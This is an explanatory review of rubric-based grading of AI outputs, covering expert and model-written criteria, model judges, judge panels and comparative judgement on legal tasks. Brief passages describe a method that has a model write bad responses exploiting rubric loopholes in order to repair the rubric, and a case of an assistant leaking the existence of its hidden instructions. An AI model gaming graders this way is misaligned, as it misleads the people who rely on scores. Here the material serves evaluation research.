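The wrong reply now earns 2 of the 8 available points. The last criterion describes a fault, so a response that "meets" it loses points. Authors and graders can easily get this backwards, so it helps to word every penalty as a plain description of the mistake.

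Sharma and colleagues used weights from −5 to +5, reserving ±4 and ±5 for criteria that decide whether a response is acceptable at all. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated office work, defines four levels of importance by their consequences. Failing a "critical" criterion makes the work essentially unusable, while an "optional" one has little effect on the work's success. Definitions like these give two experts a shared basis for discussing a criterion's weight, but they don't prevent too many criteria from being rated as important. Of the 4,836 criteria in the final benchmark, 3,156 are critical and only 98 are minor or optional, although the selection of criteria may have removed some of the less important ones.

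### What a second expert catches

Wei and colleagues report the largest number of expert corrections. A language model drafted their rubrics, and 71 experts then reviewed 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks. The experts recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges or splits, about one for every eight criteria.

The most serious faults are factual errors, since a wrong criterion penalises correct answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, checks medical guidelines against the criteria in HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test based on clinicians' conversations with AI. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, contradicted 28 and didn't cover 67. For the other 9, the relevant guideline described the evidence as lacking or disputed. These criteria had already been through an unusually thorough review. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least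 three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases.

The 28 contradictions may not all be errors. A language model did the comparison, and the paper assumes that up to 3 per cent of the model's classifications, or about 30, are wrong. A physician may also have had a good reason to depart from a guideline. The method is still useful because it gives reviewers a short list of criteria to recheck.

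Reviewers also look for good answers that the rubric would reject. One way to find them is to have someone new do the task. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), another Mercor benchmark, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks completed 96 of them from scratch. They found a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10 per cent of those tasks.

Hidden preferences are harder to spot because they seem reasonable to the person who holds them. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of software documentation, had one maintainer review each item and found that individual preferences, though defensible, changed what the benchmark measured. One of Zhang and colleagues' own rubrics may have this fault. A user asks what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The rubric requires the reply to ask for the rate rather than calculate from a guess, so a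 reply that assumed 3 per cent failed. Some users would prefer an estimate if the reply stated the assumption. *LifeSearch* limits the effect of such disagreements by allowing unavoidable preferences only in optional criteria.

The fourth common fault is scoring the same thing twice. Suppose the author of the loan rubric adds a 5-point penalty for recommending the lender's loan. A reply that recommends it already misses the 5 points for the main criterion, so it now loses 10 points for one mistake. If the author wants the mistake to count that much, they should choose this deliberately by setting the weight.

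When the experts disagreed on ComplexConstraints, a senior reviewer decided. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators write separate rubrics for each request, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. This removes personal quirks, but could also remove a correct requirement that only one annotator noticed. It's safer to ask the other annotator whether they accept a criterion than to keep it only if both wrote it.

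The experts should also record their views before discussing them. The auditors who built *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) developed much of their feedback together, so the project reports no measure of agreement. Even a criterion that experts agree on can be hard to apply. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases about whether a response met a criterion.

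### Trying the criteria on real outputs

Some faults appear only when a grader uses the rubric. Mehta and colleagues tested each criterion on the model judge that would apply it:

1. The author grades a reference response by hand.
2. The judge grades the same response. If the verdicts differ, the author checks whether the wording is ambiguous and rewrites it if so.
3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and confirms that the judge's verdict changes too.

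One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged "his heart" as a violation. The author fixed this by specifying poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. For the loan rubric, the author could edit a correct reply to say that the lender's loan is cheaper, which should make it fail the main criterion. Another useful edit is one that shouldn't change the verdict, such as replacing the APRs with the total costs.

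This procedure tests the wording on very few responses and only one judge, so another judge may still read a criterion differently. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests presentation editing, used a broader check. For each of 30 tasks, annotators made two to four files with different amounts of progress, starting from none, and compared the rubric's scores with the scores they expected. For *FinancialAuditBench*, certified accountants revised the rubrics after trying them on several models' work.

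### Three projects and the cost of expert time

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier test of health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. They had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Writing separate criteria for each conversation lets a rubric reflect the particular patient, but it leaves many criteria to check.

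*Xpertbench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 1,346 professional tasks. The expert who contributes a task also supplies a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the task and the answer, and the contributor or another expert develops it into detailed criteria, usually 15 to 40 of them. The expert labels each criterion essential, important or optional and gives it a weight from 1 to 10. At least one more expert in the same field then reviews every criterion for accuracy, clarity, size and weight, and returns the faulty ones until nobody has further objections. Senior experts also spot-check about 30 per cent of the tasks, which can indicate how common the remaining faults are.

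ComplexConstraints is much smaller. It has 75 public prompts with 1,559 criteria, and another 1,000 prompts for training. A domain expert writes the prompt and a reference response, the rubric is based on that response, and a second expert reviews the result. The most distinctive part of its method is the edits that should flip the verdict.

Several other projects state how much human time they used:

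| Project | Hours | Work included |
|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | More than 2,800 | The whole benchmark, with 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | A little over 1,100 | Building the tasks, correct answers and rubrics |
| *PPT-Eval* | About 150 | Rubrics only, starting from model drafts |

*ResearchRubrics* took an average of about 28 hours per prompt, or a little over an hour per criterion. This overstates the time spent on the rubrics because the total includes other work. The tasks are also too different for the three figures to show how much time a model's draft saves. But the figures explain why many developers would like models to write the criteria.

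### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

Zhang and colleagues made the clearest comparison. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one, and asked models to make the same choice with no rubric, with a rubric the model wrote itself, and with an expert's rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the seven models:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert's rubric |
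|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Across all seven, the expert's rubric added another 22 to 28 percentage points. Having a model write more rubrics for the same request hardly helped. Gemini 3 Flash was 75.4 per cent accurate with only two criteria picked at random from the expert's rubric, compared with 58.0 per cent with its own full rubric.

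A plausible rubric can reverse the judge's verdict. For example, one user wanted a program to translate database queries from one language to another in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The expert's rubric required the reply to admit this and say which cases it covered. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries. Using the model's rubric, the judge rejected an honest reply that covered some cases and accepted one that falsely claimed to cover them all.

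The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult ones, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Newer models have since replaced all the models they tested.

They also report that 54 to 76 per cent of the criteria from five automatic methods matched nothing in the expert's rubric, and call this the "hallucination rate". That name is too harsh, because an unmatched criterion isn't always a bad one. In *DoGBench*, 137 generated criteria were missing from the maintainers' rubrics, but 76 of them were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. When experts saw the generated rubrics after finishing their own, they often agreed with criteria they had missed, though some may have agreed out of politeness because the list looked reasonable.

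Experts and models also tend to make different mistakes. Qi and colleagues had three annotators look for their eight faults in rubrics from five collections, with these results:

| Fault | Expert-written rubrics | Model-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms with no anchor | 53% | 87% |
| Several requirements in one criterion | 26% | 60% |
| Facts to check, but no answer or limits | 42% | 47% |
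| Wrong aim or needless strictness | 63% | 20% |
| A missing requirement | 47% | 37% |
| Repeated criteria | 26% | 23% |
| Similar scores for good and poor responses | 21% | 40% |
| Full marks available for padding | 0% | 13% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 expert-written and 30 model-written rubrics, and the two groups came from different collections, so small differences mean little. The high strictness figure for experts' rubrics is surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that models wrote more criteria that were both strict and unnecessary than experts did (13.7 per cent against 8.4). The counting method may partly explain this. Qi and colleagues marked a whole rubric as faulty if the problem appeared anywhere in it, and some of their expert-written rubrics came from *ResearchRubrics*, where each has at least 20 criteria.

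Other papers from 2026 support the view that models leave things out of rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists poor coverage among the faults of generated rubrics, along with repetition and criteria that favour the worse response. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics for HealthBench lacked the fine clinical detail of those written by physicians. The generated rubrics came closer to the physicians' when the model was first given rubrics for similar questions.

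Testing a generated rubric on actual responses seems to improve it more than asking the model to think again. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checked only whether a reply named Paris as the capital of France, so a reply that also put Paris in Asia got full marks. In the paper's method, one model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third repairs the rubric, for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one step. Searching for loopholes without writing out the bad responses gave 71.7 per cent.

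*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also uses example responses, some from a strong model and some from a weak one. Its program adds criteria for whatever the draft missed and deletes any that the weak model meets noticeably more often than the strong one. The resulting scores agreed with those from experts' rubrics 9 per cent better than the best competing method's scores did. However, the deletion rule assumes that the strong model's responses are better in every respect. If newer models have acquired a fault, the rule could delete the criterion that detects it.

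Letting a model reword experts' criteria is risky. When Sharma and colleagues had a model expand and rephrase the experts' criteria, agreement between model judges and human graders fell by 15 to 22 points, probably because the new wording changed the meaning. Adding a few short examples to the experts' own wording raised agreement slightly.

Sharma and colleagues also kept models out of the first draft, because an expert who only checks a draft may accept how it frames the task. They didn't measure this effect, and *Xpertbench* and *OfficeTown* have experts check model drafts despite the risk. A cautious team can follow *DoGBench*, where experts finish their own criteria before they see a model's. This saves less time than starting from a model's draft, but the experts decide for themselves what matters most to the user, and they can still use the model's criteria to add routine checks they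 forgot.

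## Applying a rubric with human graders and model judges

The main criterion in the loan rubric requires a reply to state that the credit union's loan costs less after the fee, and to support this with APRs or total costs. One reply might say only that the credit union is cheaper once you count the fee. It fails the criterion because it gives no figures, but a generous grader might pass it for reaching the right conclusion. Another reply might give both APRs but not the calculation behind them. It meets the criterion, but a strict grader might fail it for leaving out the working, which the criterion doesn't ask for. Leading models make both mistakes, as Peng, Qi and colleagues found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026).

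### What a grader sees and returns

The simplest procedure is to show a model judge one response and one criterion and ask for "yes" or "no". Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI, another seller of expert data, do this without showing the judge the user's request. Leaving out the request works for the main loan criterion, which contains the correct figures, but it wouldn't work for the penalty for inventing a loan term, because the judge needs the request to tell which terms are invented.

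Peng and colleagues gave their judges more information. For a research report, the judge received the question, the report and one criterion. For a coding agent, it received the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. The judge had to return a verdict and a short reason. Under the project's instructions, human graders should accept a paraphrase unless the criterion requires exact wording, fail a response that meets only some of a criterion's conditions, and judge an agent by what it did, even if it had planned to do more.

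*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source program for rubric grading that lets a judge answer "cannot assess" instead of marking a criterion met or unmet. Suppose a reply to the loan question puts the monthly payments in an attached table that the judge can't open. The reply meets the 5-point main criterion and misses the 1-point criterion on early repayment. It scores 5 out of 6 (83 per cent) if the program skips the 2-point criterion on payments, but 5 out of 8 (63 per cent) if the program counts that criterion as unmet. The tester should choose between these rules before seeing any scores.

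The program also requires a reason for every verdict, which helps reviewers spot misreadings. But Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations and do not replace human review.

Many projects send each criterion to the model judge in a separate request. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria this way. The main argument for separate requests is that when a judge grades all the criteria together, its assessment of one quality may affect its verdicts on the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Separate requests cost more because three judges and 15 criteria need 45 requests for every response.

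### How often experts agree

When experts disagree with one another, a model judge can hardly agree with all of them, so its agreement with experts is best compared with their agreement with each other. In the HealthBench data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a response and one criterion. Most cases had two graders. The physicians agreed on 77.5 per cent of the cases, but they marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so much of that agreement could be chance. If every case had exactly two graders, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.36.

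*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* attributes 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts to differences in how strict the physicians were overall, and 15.8 per cent to differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case or was unexplained. Replacing a few harsh graders would therefore change little. Supplying missing information might help more, because cases with missing context or ambiguous wording had more than twice the odds of disagreement, while cases in which the medicine was uncertain did not. However, missing context and ambiguity accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation.

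Finance professionals also disagreed, even about answers that were supposed to be clearly right or wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected three verdicts on each of 1,200 model responses, 960 of them to business and finance questions and the rest to mathematics and reasoning questions. The graders could see a correct answer and could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". In 54 per cent of cases, all three chose "correct" or all three chose "incorrect". In 14 per cent, they reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure. Three graders with three options will be unanimous less often than two graders with two, so these figures don't show that finance experts are less consistent than physicians.

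A fair test measures the model and the experts in the same way. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has three senior physicians grade the same responses independently and compares each physician with the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides. The model judge is acceptable if its score is no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95 per cent confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is lenient because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the condition easier to meet.

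### How closely model judges match people

HealthBench's own grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Its macro-F1 was 0.709. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for criteria that the physicians marked as met and for those they marked as not met, so a judge that passed everything would score only about 0.44 on this data. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on 3,000 cases and got 0.707.

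Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on longer outputs. The research reports averaged about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the coding records about 49,400. Two groups of people labelled all 2,458 output-criterion pairs. They agreed on 90.4 per cent (a kappa of 0.81), and the project team settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The study measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the met criteria that the judge passes and the unmet criteria that it fails. A judge that passed everything would score 50 per cent. These are the results for four of the judges, in per cent:

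| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 91.7 |
| Reports: numbers and dates | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 90.6 |
| Reports: reasoning | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Reports: facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 86.3 |
| Coding: requested outcome | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Coding: planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 74.0 |
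| Coding: use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 74.0 |
| Coding: following rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 66.8 |

The small Qwen model was nearly as accurate as the large models on the format and numbers of a report but far less accurate on coding. Even among the three large models, the best judge depended on the type of criterion, so an overall score is a poor guide to choosing one. The two human groups averaged 94.5 per cent accuracy on reports and 90.5 per cent on coding. The comparison with the models favours the humans, because wherever the two groups agreed, their labels were used as the correct answers. The best models were therefore at least close to human accuracy on this material, and newer models have since been released.

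A judge can miss the point of a criterion. In one example, based on a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but cited the rule. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passed the assistant because it had kept the key secret.

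Agreement was lower on ProfBench, a set of professional tasks with expert-written criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues compared four judges with experts on over 3,400 response-criterion pairs, using two prompts. Kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 for every combination of judge and prompt, and with the researchers' own prompt the inexpensive GPT-5 mini did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini's verdicts had 97.2 per cent agreement across eight runs, so most of its disagreements with the experts would recur in every run, and repeating the grading wouldn't reveal them.

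On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts 64.0 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.28), compared with 72.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini (a kappa of 0.46). Non-experts are therefore poorly suited to checking a model judge in a specialist field.

Differences in the criteria probably account for part of the gap between these two studies. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that relied on subjective preference or missing information, or that combined several conditions. An ordinary rubric will contain some of these, so a tester should expect results closer to ProfBench's unless the experts have reviewed the rubric carefully.

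Graded examples can make a model judge more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade university chemistry answers against yes-or-no criteria, and it was right on 78.0 per cent of 819 decisions. With five graded examples in the prompt, it was right on 80.7 per cent. An older and much smaller model, which other researchers had trained on graded answers to the same questions, reached 86.8 per cent. If a project already has hundreds of expert grades for the questions it needs to grade, training a specialised grader may be the better choice.

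### One whole rubric or separate criteria

RAND's study, which came out in April 2026, seems to contradict the practice of judging criteria separately. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of using a rubric:

- Put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a mark.
- Have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- Judge each item on an existing list in a separate request and add up the results.
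- Have a model break a general scale into weighted subcriteria, which the judge then grades.
- Have a program search for the prompt wording that gives the smallest error on invented examples.

They tested these on four sets of expert-graded work, though not every method on every set, and measured the average distance from the experts' mark as a percentage of the scale. The whole-rubric prompt cut this error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. However, the baselines were weaker models that also had the whole rubric in one prompt. The improvement therefore shows the value of a stronger judge and doesn't reveal which method is best. That requires comparing the methods with the same model. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, in per cent:

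| Graded work | Whole rubric | Split into criteria | Rewritten rubric | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 (model's subcriteria) | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 (model's subcriteria) | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Written biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 (existing list) | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| Records of a biology agent | 3.8 | 8.6 (existing list) | 13.3 | 18.8 |

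Using the whole rubric ranked first or close to first every time. Splitting it was worse in all four rows, but for the essays and the replies to harmful requests, a model had written the subcriteria and a program had chosen their weights using invented examples. Bad subcriteria or weights would produce errors even if the judge answered every question correctly, so those two rows provide little evidence about criteria that experts have written and weighted.

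The biology answers are a better test because they already had lists of 1 to 22 items. Judging the items separately increased the error for the two larger models but reduced it for the three smaller ones (from 26.3 to 15.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku). With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

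The RAND study also evaluated the final mark, not the verdicts on individual criteria, so opposite errors could cancel out. A developer who needs to know which criterion a system failed can't rely on this. The essay graders gave a single overall mark, so a judge that forms an overall impression is doing the same job.

The length of the output also matters. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria in one request, all six judges they tested became less accurate on the long coding records, often by 10 points or more. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Length can't be the whole explanation, because RAND's agent records could run to tens of thousands of tokens, and all five models still had a smaller error when given the whole rubric than when given its items separately. Those records were graded on a single scale from 0 to 6 for how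 far the agent had got, which may be easier to judge as a whole than a set of unrelated rules.

The evidence favours a single prompt when experts give one overall mark on a general scale. Separate requests make more sense for independent yes-or-no criteria, especially if the output is long or the judge is small. The RAND team used older models and no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so it's worth trying both methods on a sample of outputs that experts have graded.

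Either method costs much less than human graders. Three administrative assistants each took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at $300 per person. GPT-4.1 graded the same number for about 19 cents, and its marks were slightly closer to the experts'.

### Leniency, order and uncertain verdicts

Model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of mathematics answers in which a model judge accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2 per cent of the right ones. Some models err in the other direction, including one that accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

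The same judge can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. In the study by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when it graded coding, but accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict about facts and format in reports. A stricter prompt doesn't reliably fix this. On coding, it raised one model's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered another's by 9.2.

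A judge's leniency can change a published score considerably. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade the same research reports from three systems against the same criteria. OpenAI's research system scored 62 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, so the ranking was more dependable than the scores. Scores from different judges shouldn't appear side by side as if they were comparable.

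If a criterion offers several options, or a judge has to choose between two responses, their order can affect the verdict. Krumdick and colleagues had each pair of responses judged in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge's choice changed. *Autorubric* shuffles the options instead. When Rao and Callison-Burch turned shuffling off, the share of correct verdicts fell by 0.4 and 4.3 points for two judges and rose by 4.6 for a third. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Text irrelevant to the criterion can also sway a judge, so a tester should include some in the responses used to check the judge.

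A plain yes or no also doesn't show how uncertain the verdict is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a user who is anxious about an interview, one warm and practical, the other correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone, so it scores four criteria out of five, and the better reply scores three. To find uncertain verdicts, Pan and colleagues ask the judge the same question in six wordings. If the answers differ, the verdict is uncertain, and the tester can give that criterion less weight or have a person grade it.

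### When the judge doesn't know the answer

A model judge is likely to accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake itself. Krumdick and colleagues measured this by having models answer the questions as well as grade other models' answers. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. When they added an expert's answer to the prompt, these figures rose to 0.59 and 0.81. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference did not help on the questions it had got wrong (0.13).

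The judges in that study date from 2024, and current models can answer many more questions. They still have the same weakness on questions they can't answer, as Claude Opus 5.5's results on the solar-cell measurements showed. Judges were also more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it themselves, particularly when they had no reference answer or only one they had written. It's therefore risky to let a model grade its own work without a trusted answer.

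A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited correct references so that they looked similar but reached a wrong answer. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement between the five judges and the experts was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered one. Judges sometimes noticed the error and overruled the reference, but the altered version usually misled them. Such errors occur in practice. In 40 questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot test, 15 of the references written by GPT-4 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. References written by GPT-4o and then checked by people gave a kappa of 0.61, so experts can save time by checking a model's answers instead of writing their own.

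### What a panel adds

An obvious way to reduce these errors is to have several models vote. That works well only if the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with this formula, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

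Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and as one vote if they always make the same errors (r = 1). Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. With that correlation, adding judges could not raise the figure above 2.6.

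The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A panel of nine equally good judges with independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9 per cent of the time. However, a tester can identify the best judge only by comparing the candidates' verdicts with human labels. Without labels, a panel at least protects against relying on a bad judge.

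Panels of model judges have done better elsewhere. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data from online shops, combined 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. Errors were more closely correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from another family helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

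There is less evidence for rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch combined judges from three model families to grade chatbot conversations, and the panel was right 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for its best member. This was probably not a fair test of panels, because one of the three judges was right only 19.4 per cent of the time on its own. Peng and colleagues had single judges vote repeatedly on the same criterion. This improved accuracy, mainly on coding, but almost all the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

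They also found that the errors of their three leading judges overlapped by only 16 per cent on reports and 21 per cent on coding. Even with so little overlap, the judges' errors are not close to independent. Suppose two judges each get 10 criteria out of 100 wrong and share 3 of those errors. Together they have made 17 different errors, so the overlap is 3 out of 17, or 18 per cent, but by chance they would be expected to share only one. The correlation is about 0.22, and by Kohli's formula three such judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. That could still be a useful improvement over one judge, and the criteria on which the three disagree are good ones to send to an expert.

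## Rubric scores compared with experts' direct preferences

Suppose two replies to the loan question both recommend the credit union. The first meets every criterion in the rubric but buries its advice in a page of repetition. The second explains the choice clearly in four sentences but doesn't mention early repayment, so it scores 7 out of 8. A grader who applies the rubric perfectly will rank the first reply higher, though many advisers would rather send the second. The rubric's writers could add a criterion on brevity, but they would have to think of every such quality in advance.

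The main alternative to rubric scoring is to show an expert two replies and ask which is better. Researchers in education call this comparative judgement, and the idea dates from a 1927 paper by Thurstone, according to *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024). This method removes the effect of differences in experts' strictness. A harsh expert who would have given the replies 4 and 5 makes the same choice as a lenient one who would have given them 7 and 8.

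### Turning choices into a ranking

Experts won't always agree on a pair, so a tester needs a way to combine their choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength s and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose 15 experts compare three replies, A, B and C, in every pairing. A program adjusts the strengths until the number of wins that the model predicts for each reply equals the number it actually had. Here, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit exactly:

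| Pair | Result | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10 to 5 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% for A |
| B against C | 10 to 5 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% for B |
| A against C | 12 to 3 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% for A |

The ranking is A, B, C. If nobody had compared A with C, the other two results would still have given the same strengths. Experts therefore don't need to see every pair, which for 100 replies would mean 4,950 comparisons.

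Only the ratios between strengths affect the predictions, so strengths of 400, 200 and 100 would fit equally well. Three replies that all recommend the wrong loan would also get the same strengths if they produced the same results. The model therefore doesn't measure whether even the best reply is good enough to use.

### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods directly on legal work. Stanford researchers worked on the project with two companies that have an interest in the subject. Harvey, which sells legal AI software, supplied 30 tasks and their rubrics, and Snorkel AI recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers. The tasks included revising an indemnification clause and finding contradictions in trial documents.

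Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate", so that the correct order of the answers would be known. The prompts differed only in the level they set for six traits: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. A partner at a large law firm found the differences plausible.

For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels. The lawyer either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. About 17 lawyers used each method on each task, producing 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

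| Result | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the intended order, 0 means no relation to that order, and −1 means the reverse order. With only three levels, swapping two neighbours lowers a task's correlation from 1 to 0.5. For the second row, the researchers treated the answer with the higher rubric score as preferred and counted a tie as half.

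The first row makes the gap look much larger than the second because pooling magnifies small differences in accuracy. If 17 independent people are each right 66.9 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. If each is right 54.2 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 64 per cent of the time. The actual results were similar, with pooled preferences putting "good" above "intermediate" on 93 per cent of tasks and pooled rubric scores doing so on 60 per cent. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang pointed out that even judges who are right 51 per cent of the time will reach a correlation near 1 if there are enough of them.

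The pooled figure applies to a benchmark that collects many judgements on each system. In the second row, which applies when a partner asks one colleague to choose between two drafts, the preference contradicts the intended order one time in three. The rubrics still did worse on that measure, by 12.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

Yang and colleagues also gave the same work to eight model judges, and all eight matched the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them. These are the results for five of them, with the lawyers' for comparison:

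| Grader | Correct by preference | Correct by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores failed to put the three levels in the intended order, largely because of the penalties. On average, the points it gave for meeting criteria rose with each level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its deductions for faults also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which "excellent" scored above "intermediate" rose from 37 to 83 per cent. With the lawyers' scores, that share rose only from 57 to 63 per cent.

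The deductions may have been justified, in which case the label "excellent" was wrong. A model told to examine every implication and take firm positions has more opportunities to make mistakes, and a client would want a grader to penalise those mistakes.

### What the lawyers and the rubrics were measuring

The labels record what the prompt asked for. Harvey's experts had written their rubrics for a different purpose. According to Yang's talk, the rubric for a task on a deposition transcript awards points for mentioning particular phrases, so three answers that all mention them get the same points for doing so, even if they differ in nuance. When the researchers compared the lawyers' scores on individual criteria for answers from different levels, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties.

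The researchers reply that the rubrics and the six traits overlap. They sampled five rubrics and matched 67 of the 84 criteria to one of the traits, usually completeness. A rubric could therefore work as intended and still miss most of what the prompts had changed. This is a weakness if lawyers care about depth and judgement, as they presumably do, but it is a weakness of these particular rubrics. Criteria that described good judgement might have done better.

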